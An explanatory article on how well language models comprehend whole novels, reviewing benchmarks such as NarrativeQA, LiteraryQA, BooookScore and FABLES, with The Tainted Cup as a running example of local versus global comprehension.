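# How well language models understand whole novels, and what this implies for story-arc accounts of their behaviour

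## What is the difference between knowing a novel's facts and understanding the whole story?

Large language models, the programs behind most AI chatbots, learn from very large collections of text how to continue text they are given. Many can now take in a whole novel at once and answer questions about it, and researchers use novels to test how well models understand long texts. Models often answer questions about a single scene well but do worse when the answer depends on the whole book.

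*The Tainted Cup* (2024), a fantasy murder mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett, raises both sorts of question. In the first chapter (free to read on Random House's page for the book), an officer leads the narrator, Din Kol, through a gate hung with dangerous vines. One sentence explains how they get past. The officer is carrying a "key", a small vial of reagents, and without it the vines would have paralysed them both.

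Much later Din finds another such key in a wooden chest belonging to Rona Aristan, the secretary of a murdered engineer called Blas. Nusis, an expert on the Empire's altered plants, tries to work out which gate it opens and fails. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a test built from true and false claims about recent novels, and one of its published examples uses this episode. The true claim is that Nusis cannot identify the portal, and the false claim is that she can. A human reader explained that she fails because the object is not a key but a cure for dappleglass, the plant contagion that killed Blas.

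A reader might judge that pair of claims correctly from whatever scene reports Nusis's failure, but explaining the failure takes far more of the book. The opening chapter shows what a reagents key looks like and introduces Blas as a corpse. According to SuperSummary's guide to *The Tainted Cup*, chapters 36 and 37 reveal that Blas had helped a rich family block the cure, then kept a stolen sample disguised as a reagents key so that he could blackmail them. By then someone has killed Nusis for the key, and in chapter 38 the killer breaks into the detective's rooms because the detective has falsely said that the key is there. A reader who still believes that the vial opens a gate can't make sense of these events.

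Local comprehension is understanding what a single sentence or continuous passage of a story establishes, while global comprehension is understanding what can be established only by combining widely separated parts. Local questions can still be hard, since a passage may run for pages and leave much unsaid. The distinction is older than language models. *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022) takes it from the psychologist Walter Kintsch, who separated a text's microstructure, roughly its individual scenes, from its macrostructure, the organisation of the entire story. Readers have to infer the macrostructure by connecting the scenes.

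### Tokens and context windows

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens for its Gemini models. The rate can also vary between models from the same company. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens hold about 750,000 words on its older Claude models, but only about 555,000 on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models.

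The 67 books that Karpinska and colleagues collected, almost all fiction from 2023 and 2024, give an idea of how long novels are. They average about 98,600 words, or 127,000 tokens, and range from 49,000 to 336,000 tokens. At Anthropic's newer rate, the average book would be about 178,000 tokens, so a token count means little unless one knows which tokenizer produced it.

A model's context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that it can process at once. The window has to hold the book, the question, the model's answer and any reasoning it writes out first. In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, had a window of 128,000 tokens, barely longer than the average book in the collection. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, has a window of a million tokens according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, enough to hold the longest of the 67 books twice. In a conversation, each message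 and reply also stays in the window until the service drops the oldest turns or replaces them with a summary.

A model with all of *The Tainted Cup* in its context window has access to every sentence about the key, but it may still fail to pick out the relevant ones or connect them. Anthropic compares the window to working memory and warns that more text is not automatically better, because accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows. It calls this "context rot" and adds that some models are less affected than others.

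The comparison with human memory is limited, though, because a person who has reached chapter 37 no longer has chapter 1 in view, while a model has both in full. The model's job is easier in that respect, but it still needs a way to identify which of a hundred thousand words bear on each other.

### Situation models

Psychologists describe a human reader's understanding of a story as a situation model. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, define situation models as integrated mental representations of a described state of affairs, as distinct from a memory of the wording.

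In an experiment that Bransford, Barclay and Franks published in 1972, some people heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Many of these listeners later thought they had heard that the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. Others heard that the turtles rested beside the log, and they rarely made the corresponding mistake. Only one pronoun changes in either case, but a fish that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log, so both versions describe the same scene. When the turtles are beside the log, the two versions describe different scenes. The listeners seem to have remembered the scene but not the pronoun.

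Sentences can also be linked to one another without giving the reader any situation to model. Zwaan and Radvansky borrow an example from Samet and Schank in which two fishmongers fight in a Danish town. One of them has a cousin in prison. He was living in Italy when the cousin was first convicted, his wife has lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Each sentence refers to something in the one before. A reader could answer a local question about any of them, but there is no overall story to ask a global question about.

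Zwaan and Radvansky propose that readers track the time, place, cause, goal and characters of each event. As readers take in a sentence, they build a small model of what it describes, then add it to an integrated model of everything that came before. A whole novel doesn't fit in short-term memory, so Zwaan and Radvansky suggest that skilled readers keep the integrated model in long-term memory and hold only cues for quickly retrieving it in short-term memory. An unfinished goal is a good cue. If a student called Peter is on his way to ask a professor about a draft and stops to chat with a friend, the reader keeps the visit in mind until Peter makes it or gives it up.

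Detective fiction relies heavily on this. The reader of *The Tainted Cup* wonders about the key for many chapters, and the answer then changes their understanding of what the object is, why Nusis failed and why someone wanted her dead. It also changes their view of what sort of man Blas was, thirty-odd chapters after his body was found.

Human readers do not track everything in a story. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that people follow a story's spatial layout unless someone asks them to, and they complain that most experiments looked at only one of the five headings at a time. The turtle experiment used single sentences rather than anything as long as a novel. Still, people plainly follow plots across many chapters and even several books, which Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, attribute to situation models.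 They add that the brain's language areas do not appear to track structure above the clause. A different network, which also follows stories told without words, probably tracks the longer-range structure.

Situation models also differ from schemas, which are general knowledge of how a type of situation goes. In Zwaan and Radvansky's restaurant example, the schema covers ordering, eating and paying, while the situation model covers a particular lunch with a friend on a particular Thursday. Someone who has read a lot of mysteries has a schema that helps them guess that the detective will gather the suspects near the end, but it is little help in working out details specific to one novel, such as what was in the vial.

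Mahowald and colleagues see two difficulties for language models in building anything like a situation model. A model has to extract information from many sentences in a row, and it has to update its information about people and things as it reads more. Longer context windows help with extraction but not particularly with updating, which can go wrong within a dozen words. In one error they cite, Arthur doesn't own a dog, and then the dog is brown. In 2024 they thought the evidence on updating was mixed, with some studies suggesting that models could do it, and they left the question open even for short texts. Models have changed a great deal since then.

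### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Testing global comprehension takes a lot of human reading. Sang and colleagues point out that whoever writes a question about a long story must first read and thoroughly understand it, which is why most of the tests they surveyed in 2022 used short stories or brief extracts. Asking a model for a summary does draw on the whole book, but the result is difficult to interpret because a bad summary can come from bad writing as easily as from bad reading.

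The needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023, avoids the expense. The tester inserts one sentence at a chosen depth in a long text and asks the model for the information in it. For example, the tester could insert a sentence giving a locker's code as 4417 into the middle of *The Tainted Cup*, then ask for the code. A program can repeat this at many depths to find which parts of the context window the model can recover a sentence from.

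Failing this test is much more informative than passing it. A model that cannot find a planted sentence in chapter 20 is unlikely to connect chapter 20 with anything else, but a model can find the locker code without having any idea who Nusis is. Karpinska and colleagues object that the planted sentence contains the entire answer, so the model needs nothing else from the book. The sentence is also unrelated to the surrounding text, which makes it easier to spot, whereas Nusis's vial appears in a book with other keys and other vials. They consider the task too artificial to stand in for real uses. A later version called RULER adds several kinds of needle and other artificial tasks. Its filler text may share the needle's topic but never forms one connected story.

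### Contamination

Real novels avoid these problems but introduce contamination, which is a model's exposure during training to a test book or to writing about it. Language models train on enormous quantities of text from the web, and for a famous novel this probably includes the book itself as well as reviews, essays and plot summaries. A model that correctly names the woman in Mr Rochester's attic may be drawing on student essays about *Jane Eyre*, and it might give the same answer if the relevant chapters were missing from the copy in its context window. Mahowald and colleagues warn that testing a model on material from its training data produces highly inflated scores.

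Changing the names in a novel does not reliably stop a model from recognising it. One earlier test, ∞Bench, replaced the main names in well-known novels to disguise them. When Karpinska and colleagues showed excerpts from the altered books to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, it identified the original novel and the changes.

Contamination seems likely to inflate models' scores most on global questions. SuperSummary's guide states in one sentence that the key from Aristan's safe house was the cure in disguise. A human reader must read some 400 pages to answer a question about this, but a model trained on the guide could answer by recalling that sentence. The question would then test memory of other people's summaries rather than global comprehension, and we couldn't tell the difference from the score alone.

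Testers can use new books, as Karpinska and colleagues mostly did, and keep their questions private. This protection weakens over time. *The Tainted Cup* came out in February 2024 and won the Hugo Award for best novel the following year, and study guides now summarize its plot chapter by chapter. The two claims about Nusis are on a public website with the explanation underneath. The training data for a 2026 model may well include all of this.

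The difference between local and global comprehension also matters for story-arc accounts, which hold that a model's behaviour over a long conversation follows the course a story of that kind would take. It takes widely separated parts of a story to establish an arc, and a conversation occupies the same context window as a novel would. If models connect distant parts of a book poorly when they read, it is unclear how much of an arc they can follow when they write the text themselves.

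## What did NarrativeQA test?

NarrativeQA, a set of 46,765 questions about books and film scripts, was an early attempt to test comprehension of whole stories without paying people to read whole books. In *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) had people write questions from plot summaries, then asked models to answer them from the full text.

Another reason to use summaries was that Kočiský and colleagues expected question writers who never saw the story to be much less likely to ask about a single passage. In earlier reading tests, the question writers usually had the passage in front of them, and a model could often answer by finding the sentence that most resembled the question.

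### Questions written from plot summaries

The books came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright works, and the scripts from websites that collect them. Kočiský and colleagues matched each book and script by title to a Wikipedia plot summary, then had people check the matches. They report 1,567 stories, though their tables add up to 1,572 (783 books and 789 scripts). The stories average about 60,000 tokens and the summaries about 650.

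Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each wrote ten questions, with answers, from a story's summary. They were told to imagine testing students who had read the story but not the summary, to use their own words and to avoid yes-or-no questions. This produced about 30 questions per story. Other workers then answered each question afresh from the same summary, so most questions have two reference answers. They judged 2.3% of the questions unanswerable.

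One published example comes from the script of *Jacob's Ladder*, a 1990 film about a Vietnam veteran. The question is what injury leads to Jacob's death, and the answer is a bayonet wound to the stomach. An attacker stabs him early in the script, but a doctor in a field hospital doesn't pronounce him dead until the very end. Someone who had read only the stabbing scene would know about the wound without knowing that it killed him. Kočiský and colleagues hoped to collect questions like this one, which require global comprehension.

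### Answering from the summary and from the story

The dataset supports two tasks with the same questions. The model gets the summary in the easier task and only the full story in the harder one. It usually writes its own answer, but it can also rank the 30 or so candidate answers for that story.

Kočiský and colleagues marked free answers with overlap metrics, which compare the wording of a model's answer with that of the reference answers. One of these, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then calculates what share of the model's answer those words make up (precision, *P*) and what share of the reference (recall, *R*). If the two are given equal weight, the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which can be written on a scale from 0 to 100.

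For example, one question asks whom Philip, the hero of Somerset Maugham's *Of Human Bondage*, goes to live with after his mother dies. A reference answer is "His aunt and uncle".

- "Aunt and uncle" shares three words with it. That is all of the answer and three quarters of the reference, so the score is 86.
- "His aunt and cousin" is wrong, but it also shares three words, and scores 75.
- "Philip was sent to live with his aunt Louisa and uncle William Carey" is right and contains all four reference words. They are only 4 of its 13 words, so it scores 47.

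The other metrics have similar problems. BLEU counts matching words and short phrases, while METEOR is somewhat less strict because it also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches.

Kočiský and colleagues got a human score by comparing one reference answer with the other. The resulting ROUGE-L of 57 is a more realistic target than 100. The main results on the test stories were as follows.

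| Method (2017) | ROUGE-L, given the summary | ROUGE-L, given the full story |
|---|---|---|
| Text search using the question | 14.9 | 6.5 |
| Neural network given no text at all | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Attention Sum Reader, which picks words from the text one by one | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Span prediction, which copies one continuous stretch | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Oracle, which searches using the correct answer | 59.9 | 49.9 |
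| People | 57.0 | not tested |

The oracle is given the correct answer and picks the stretch of text most similar to it, so its score gives an idea of how well a system could do by copying. That score is ten points lower on the full stories than on the summaries, because the wording of the answers came from the summaries.

Neural networks in 2017 could not process a whole book, so a search program cut each story into chunks of about 200 words and passed on the ones most similar to the question. The networks still got almost nothing from the books. The best one scored 14.0, against 13.2 for a network given only the question, and on the ranking version of the test the question-only network scored slightly higher.

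Kočiský and colleagues describe the task as easy for humans, but their human score comes from people who had read the summary. The 43-point gap on full stories is therefore between people who had a page of text and models that had a book. People's score from the book alone is unknown, but it would presumably be much higher than the models' 14.

### Does a question drawn from a summary need the whole story?

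Many of NarrativeQA's questions look like requests for a name or a simple fact. About 38% begin with "what" and 23% with "who", compared with 10% for "why" and 9% for "how". The answers average under five tokens, and around 30% of them appear word for word in the story.

Short answers can still be hard to find. "Who killed Blas?" has a very short answer, but readers of *The Tainted Cup* need most of the book to find it. Having the answer in the text also doesn't help much if it is the name of a character who appears throughout the book.

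The bigger worry is that someone writing questions from a plot summary, while unable to ask about a minor detail in chapter 12, can easily ask about something the book repeats in every chapter. For example, a summary of *The Tainted Cup* could prompt a question about what was really in Aristan's vial or about who narrates the story. The first chapter reveals the narrator, so only the question about the vial would test global comprehension.

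Kočiský and colleagues report that most of their questions require reading at least several paragraphs, and that some require passages spread through the story. They base this on a small manual check of three films. Of the three examples they print as representative, only the one from *Jacob's Ladder* clearly depends on scenes that are far apart. The *Ghostbusters II* question is how Oscar is related to Dana. He is her son, which a reader can infer from one scene in which a man compliments her on the good-looking kid in her buggy. The *Armageddon 2419 A.D.* question is in what year the hero wakes from his long sleep, and the answer is in both a single paragraph and the title.

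Later experiments suggest that a single page is often enough to answer a question. In *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024), a keyword search picked one page for each question about the 177 test books, leaving out more than 97% of the text. PaLM 2-L, a Google model, then answered from that page. A second model judged the answers, accepting 43.5% under a strict standard and 55% under a lenient one. PaLM 2-L may have answered some questions correctly because it had seen the books in training, since they are old and freely available online. On the other hand, the search will sometimes have missed a page that contained the answer. The result is therefore only a rough guide to how many questions can be answered from one page, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all of them need the whole book.

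*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) provides weaker evidence. Its model summarised a book piece by piece, then summarised its own summaries. A separate question-answering model that saw only these summaries got results on NarrativeQA competitive with the best systems of the time. This suggests that the questions tend to be about facts prominent enough to be kept in a summary, although those systems still performed poorly.

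Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, sorted long-text tests by how much information a question needs and how hard that information is to find. They rated NarrativeQA low on both, along with simple needle-in-a-haystack tests, but stressed that the sorting was subjective. Yang (2024), in *Retrieval Or Holistic Understanding?*, gave a model short samples of a text and used its answers to estimate how much of the text each question needs. The NarrativeQA questions in L-Eval, a popular collection of tests, seemed to need more of the text than those in LongBench, another collection. NarrativeQA's difficulty apparently depends on which of its 46,765 questions a tester selects.

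NarrativeQA therefore seems to mix questions that require understanding the whole story with many that need only a prominent fact. The dataset doesn't label the two kinds, so we can't tell from a model's overall score which kind it got right.

### Questions about events

In *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021), Mou, Yang and colleagues made the most detailed study of what the questions ask. They built a stronger version of the 2017 approach, in which one model ranks a book's passages by relevance to the question and another reads the top few and writes an answer. On full stories it reached a ROUGE-L of 29.2. The best previously published system had scored 22.4, and a newer language model that was given no story text scored 16.8.

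Five annotators then sorted 1,000 of the questions by type. About three quarters concerned events. Roughly a third of the 1,000 asked for one component of an event, such as where it happened or who was involved, and around 41% asked how an event related to something else, usually another event. Only 23% asked about a fixed fact, such as the name of a character's sister, though such questions are the main type in most other question-answering datasets.

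The system did much better on the fixed facts:

| What the question asks for | Share of questions | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| A relation between people or things | 11.0% | 40.5 |
| An attribute of a person or thing | 12.0% | 34.1 |
| A person, place or thing involved in an event | 28.3% | 27.4 |
| What happened before, during or after something | 12.6% | 28.0 |
| An event or attribute that forms part of another event | 15.4% | 23.0 |
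| The cause of an event | 12.6% | 22.9 |

An example of the last type is the question of why Barabas, in Christopher Marlowe's play *The Jew of Malta*, is angry with the governor. The answer is that the governor robbed him. A question about an event within an event might be what a character vowed to help with, and the answer would be finding a gold mine.

A low score here could mean that the ranking model failed to find the right passages or that the reading model failed to understand them. Mou and colleagues found evidence of both. When they let the search use the correct answer as well as the question, the overall score rose from 29.2 to 39.3, so better retrieval would have helped a lot. They also gave the reading model the plot summary, which removed the need for retrieval. It scored 66.9 overall but only 55.0 on questions whose answers contained a verb, which they used as a sign that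 the answer was an event.

Some of that 12-point gap probably comes from the metric. A correct explanation of why someone is angry loses marks if it is worded differently from the reference answers, whereas a name like "Brenda" can only be written one way. The model's 66.9 is also higher than the human score of 57, but this doesn't show that it read the summaries better than people did. It had trained on thousands of NarrativeQA answers and could learn their clipped style. Its answers could also match either of two references, whereas the human answers had only one to match.

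A question about an event doesn't have to be global either. Mou and colleagues count "Where was Armitage discovered alive?" as an event question, and a single sentence could answer it. Causes are more likely to be far from their effects, so the low score on causal questions fits the idea that models struggle to connect distant scenes, but the study did not measure those distances.

### Tests that kept only the summaries

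Many later benchmarks include NarrativeQA, but a NarrativeQA score does not always mean that a model read a book. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) compared models on a wide range of tasks. For NarrativeQA they used only the summaries, with one randomly chosen question per story. In their example, the model has to say who Mark Hunter is, and the answer is in the first sentence of the summary, which describes him as a high school student who runs a pirate radio station from his parents' basement.

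The paper used one question per story because of the cost of testing every question. It doesn't say why the stories themselves were left out, but they probably would not fit in the models' context windows. For a related test based on Wikipedia, the paper explains that limited context windows made it necessary to show models a passage instead of the full page. A story of 60,000 tokens would have been much harder to fit for the models of 2022.

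HELM's version is a reasonable test of reading a few paragraphs. It measures little of what reading a novel requires, because whoever wrote the summary has already selected the important events and connected them.

Context windows are now far larger, but researchers still cut the dataset down because of cost. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), a study of storing information in a small set of weights added to a model, used 40 NarrativeQA documents of between 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. These are full texts, but much shorter than a typical novel. The study still scores answers with ROUGE-L.

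### LiteraryQA

By 2025 models could read most of NarrativeQA's books in full, but their scores on it remained low. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) examined whether the models, the dataset or the metrics were responsible, and found serious problems with the dataset and the metrics.

Bonomo and colleagues started with the 355 stories in NarrativeQA's test set and set aside the film scripts, which left 177 books. Eight of these were paired with a summary of a different work, so their 320 questions were impossible to answer from the text. Another 20 were plays, and 11 were not narratives. Removing all three groups left 138 books. They then stripped out web formatting, licence notices and other stray text, which shortened the average book by about 3,000 tokens.

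Some of the questions also had problems. One asked why a new ship arrives from Liverpool, when the summary describes a new crew. Another, on Max Beerbohm's *Zuleika Dobson*, asked how Zuleika chooses to leave Oxford, but one of its two reference answers, "All of the undergraduate students," doesn't answer that question.

Over 4,000 questions were left, so Bonomo and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, compare each question and answer with the summary and rewrite any that seemed faulty. It changed 38% of them. Many of the changes only improved the phrasing, so the true error rate was lower. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the corrections. When the model had changed only the question or only the answers, they judged about 95% of its corrections to be sound. When it had changed both, the figure was 65%, and they dropped all such cases. After they also removed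 duplicates, 3,785 questions remained.

This cleaning corrects mismatches with the summary, but it would not correct mistakes in the summary or make any question more global.

#### Comparing the metrics with human judgement

Bonomo and colleagues next had seven models answer 500 questions from each version of the dataset, and two of the researchers rated every answer from 1 to 5. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each metric's ranking of the models matched the ranking from the human ratings. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings with the number that are in opposite orders. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the metric is no better than a random ordering.

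ROUGE-L, the most widely used metric, scored 0.03 on the original NarrativeQA and 0.06 on the cleaned version, so it was nearly useless for telling which of these models was better. METEOR did much better on the cleaned version, at 0.44.

A language model can judge the answers instead. When three judge models were given the question, the reference answers and a scoring guide, their agreement with human raters on the cleaned questions was between 0.33 and 0.45. Agreement rose to between 0.52 and 0.69 when both the models and the raters also saw the plot summary, which lets a judge accept a correct answer that matches neither reference. The 0.69 came from Prometheus 2, a small open model trained for judging.

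These numbers are imprecise because seven models give only 21 pairs to compare. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.69 runs from 0.33 to 0.98. How much the cleaning helped the judges is also unclear. Agreement for Prometheus 2 without the summary rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while agreement for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, fell from 0.35 to 0.33. Still, the models' scores on the full cleaned test set are another reason to distrust ROUGE-L, which ranks NExtLong-8B first, while Prometheus 2 rates it narrowly last.

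| Model | ROUGE-L | Prometheus 2 rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| NExtLong-8B | 41.6 | 2.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 | 2.98 |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.7 | 3.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.0 | 3.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 2.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.3 | 3.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 23.0 | 2.86 |

Answer length probably explains much of the disagreement. ROUGE-L gives higher scores to answers about as long as the references, which are only a few words, so a model that replies in full sentences scores lower, as the long answer about Philip's aunt and uncle did.

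Claude 3.5 Haiku's top place in the ratings should be read with some caution, because the same model rewrote many of the questions and reference answers. Its ROUGE-L on the 138 books rose from 21.7 to 25.3 after the rewriting, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's barely changed. Some of the new reference answers may be worded more like Claude's own.

The best rating was only 3.30 out of 5. But all seven models were small or inexpensive ones from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Llama 3.1 also received the longest books with the ends cut off.

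## Are models' summaries of whole books accurate and well balanced?

NarrativeQA's question writers worked from summaries written by people. When a model writes the summary, it has to choose the important events and connect them itself, so its mistakes may show how well it understood the book.

When human readers checked models' summaries in 2024, they found about 91% of the best model's claims accurate but complained of omissions in half of its summaries. Leading models of 2026 cover most of a novel's chapters but focus more on endings than human summarisers do.

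### Summarising a book in pieces

In 2023 GPT-4's context window held about 8,000 tokens, far too few for a novel. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of summarising books longer than the window, both of which start by cutting the book into chunks that fit.

In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk separately, merges neighbouring summaries, then keeps merging the results until one summary is left. For example, a novel of 120,000 tokens splits into 59 chunks of up to 2,048 tokens. If the model merges summaries in pairs, the 59 become 30, then 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1. When merging, the model also gets an earlier merged summary as context.

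In incremental updating, the model reads the book in order and keeps one running summary. It summarises the first chunk, then revises the summary after each later chunk to include anything important. Whenever the summary grows past a set length, the model compresses it.

Either method can lose a connection between distant chapters. Under hierarchical merging, a model would summarise the late chapters of *The Tainted Cup* without having seen the early ones, so it might read that a vial held a cure without knowing that anyone had mistaken it for a key. Under incremental updating, the model would know about the mistake only if that detail had stayed in the summary through every revision.

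Chang and colleagues tested incremental and hierarchical summarising on 100 books published within the previous year, averaging 190,000 tokens each. Four annotators read GPT-4's summaries but not the books, marked whatever confused them and wrote a question about it. They marked 840 problems in the incremental summaries and 353 in the hierarchical ones.

The most common problem was missing information about a person, place or object. One summary says that "a mysterious man" introduces the hero, Proctor, to something called Arrivalism, and the annotator asked who the man was. Other summaries left out events or causes, jumped suddenly in time, repeated themselves, included irrelevant details or had faulty wording. Some contradicted themselves, including one in which Proctor marries his brother to a woman who is apparently their mother.

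Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the same eight kinds of problem, to avoid paying annotators for every new test. A summary's BooookScore is the percentage of its sentences in which GPT-4 finds none. Human checkers agreed with 78% of the problems GPT-4 flagged and 80% of those the annotators flagged, so GPT-4's flags were about as reliable as the annotators'.

| Model (2023) | Chunk size in tokens | Score, hierarchical merging | Score, incremental updating |
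|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2,048 | 72.4 | could not do the task |

With small chunks, hierarchical merging produced more coherent summaries than incremental updating, probably because its instructions are simpler. Larger chunks meant fewer revisions and raised the coherence score of Claude 2's incremental summaries by 12 points. Annotators favoured the hierarchical summaries overall, but only by 54% to 44%, and they preferred the incremental ones for detail in 83% of comparisons.

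A coherent summary can still be wrong about the book, and annotators who hadn't read the book couldn't tell. Chang and colleagues found that when Claude 2 summarized *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, it named the wrong woman as one character's mother. With the larger chunks, it also left out the first generation's entire story and concentrated on the end of the book.

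### Checking summaries against the book

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested accuracy by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. They recruited 14 readers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and chose 26 books from those the readers listed. The books average 121,000 tokens. Many are romances, fantasies or thrillers, and one, *The Wager*, is narrative non-fiction. All but two came out in 2023 or 2024, which limits the risk that the models had seen them in training.

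In February 2024, five models summarised each book by hierarchical merging. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims that each made sense on their own. A reader marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave a reason, and quoted evidence where possible. Readers spent about 11 hours judging the five summaries of one book and earned $200 for it.

| Model (February 2024) | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
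|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Claude 3 Opus did much better than the others. Chunk size probably doesn't explain its lead, although it had the largest chunks and often received the whole book in one prompt. GPT-4 Turbo also read very large chunks, but did no better than GPT-4, which had to build its summaries from dozens of small chunks.

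A typical Claude 3 Opus summary contained 23 claims, so a faithfulness rate of 91% means that about two were not fully faithful. Only four of the 130 summaries were faithful in every claim (a footnote in the paper gives five), and Claude wrote none of those four. In the worst summary, two thirds of the claims were wrong or only partly right.

The readers' judgements seem fairly reliable. Second readers of two of the books agreed with the original label on 91% of 115 claims. Kim and colleagues also compared equivalent claims in the first and last summaries judged by the same reader, and the labels matched in all 46 cases. But if two readers disagree about 9% of claims, it would be hard to show with this method whether a newer model had improved on a score of 91%.

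#### What the models got wrong

Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. The largest group, 39%, concerned the state of a character or relationship. In one summary of the fantasy romance *Divine Rivals*, Roman Kitt's father pressures him to join the family business, but in the book his father is bribing people to get Roman the job he wants. Another 32% concerned events. Claims about causes made up 11%, as did claims about the book as a whole, such as whether its narrative is linear. The rest were about characters' thoughts and feelings.

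Readers needed indirect reasoning to refute about half of the 205 claims. Only 37% directly contradicted the text, such as the claim that a character called Maggie had a brief affair with a doctor, whom the book plainly describes as her husband.

A summary's claim can be especially hard to refute when it describes an event that never happens. One summary of *Yellowface*, a thriller about a writer who steals her dead friend's manuscript, says that the friend's mother finds out and confronts the thief. The reader objected that this never happens. No single sentence in the novel can be quoted to disprove the claim, and someone who had read only half the book could not rule it out.

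This fits the idea that models have trouble with global comprehension, but it is not direct evidence for it. A reader can also draw an inference from a single scene, and the figure of one half doesn't show how far apart the relevant passages were. Some of the claims were also matters of opinion. One reader rejected the statement that the narrator of *Yellowface* admires her friend, but other readers might well accept it.

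### Can models find the false claims?

Human checking is too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Kim and colleagues tried to automate it. They gave language models 723 claims to check about seven of the books, and varied how much of the book they supplied with each claim. Readers had marked 69 of the claims as unfaithful.

They scored the checkers with F1, which combines precision and recall by the same formula as ROUGE-L. For unfaithful claims, precision is the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags.

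| What the checker received with the claim | Checker (2024) | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPT-4 Turbo | 30.5 | 16.7 |
| Quotations chosen by the human reader | GPT-4 Turbo | 67.5 | 25.9 |
| Five passages found by keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 77.9 | 24.9 |
| The whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 93.2 | 38.6 |
| The whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 95.5 | 58.2 |

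The high scores on faithful claims mean very little, because 90% of the claims were faithful and a checker that approved everything would have scored 95.0 on them. The important test is finding the false claims, and the best score on that was 58.

The checkers did better when given the whole book than when given the quotations that human readers had chosen as evidence. These quotations were often short and full of pronouns, so they made sense to someone who knew the book but not to a model that saw them in isolation. For claims about theme or style, some readers said that only the entire book would be enough evidence. This difficulty also led to the creation of NoCha.

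Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, got better results by checking claims in steps. They made new hierarchical summaries of 22 of the same books, this time keeping all the intermediate summaries, and extracted 734 claims. Their system starts with the summaries that the model merged last. It selects sentences relevant to a claim, checks whether they support it, then does the same with the text those summaries were made from. It stops when it reaches the book itself or finds the claim unsupported several times in a row.

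Using GPT-4o, the system caught 71% of the claims that the book did not fully support, and 76% of the claims it flagged were real errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught only 31% when it had the whole book, and GPT-4.1 Mini caught 18%. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the models differ, but tracing a claim through short passages seems to have been much easier than checking it against a whole novel at once.

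The system can also show where an error probably entered. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that each extra step in a summarising process gives a model another chance to make something up, which later steps can then repeat. A model that reads the book in one go avoids this risk but leaves no intermediate summaries to trace.

More recent models have been better at detecting errors, at least on a different test. *LongNovel* (2026) gives a model up to about 100,000 tokens of fiction and a summary, and has it judge how consistent the two are. Half of the summaries contain serious errors, so guessing would score 50%. At the longest length, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83%, GPT-5.2 scored 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67%. DeepSeek's model did no worse at that length than at 16,000 tokens, where it scored 79%.

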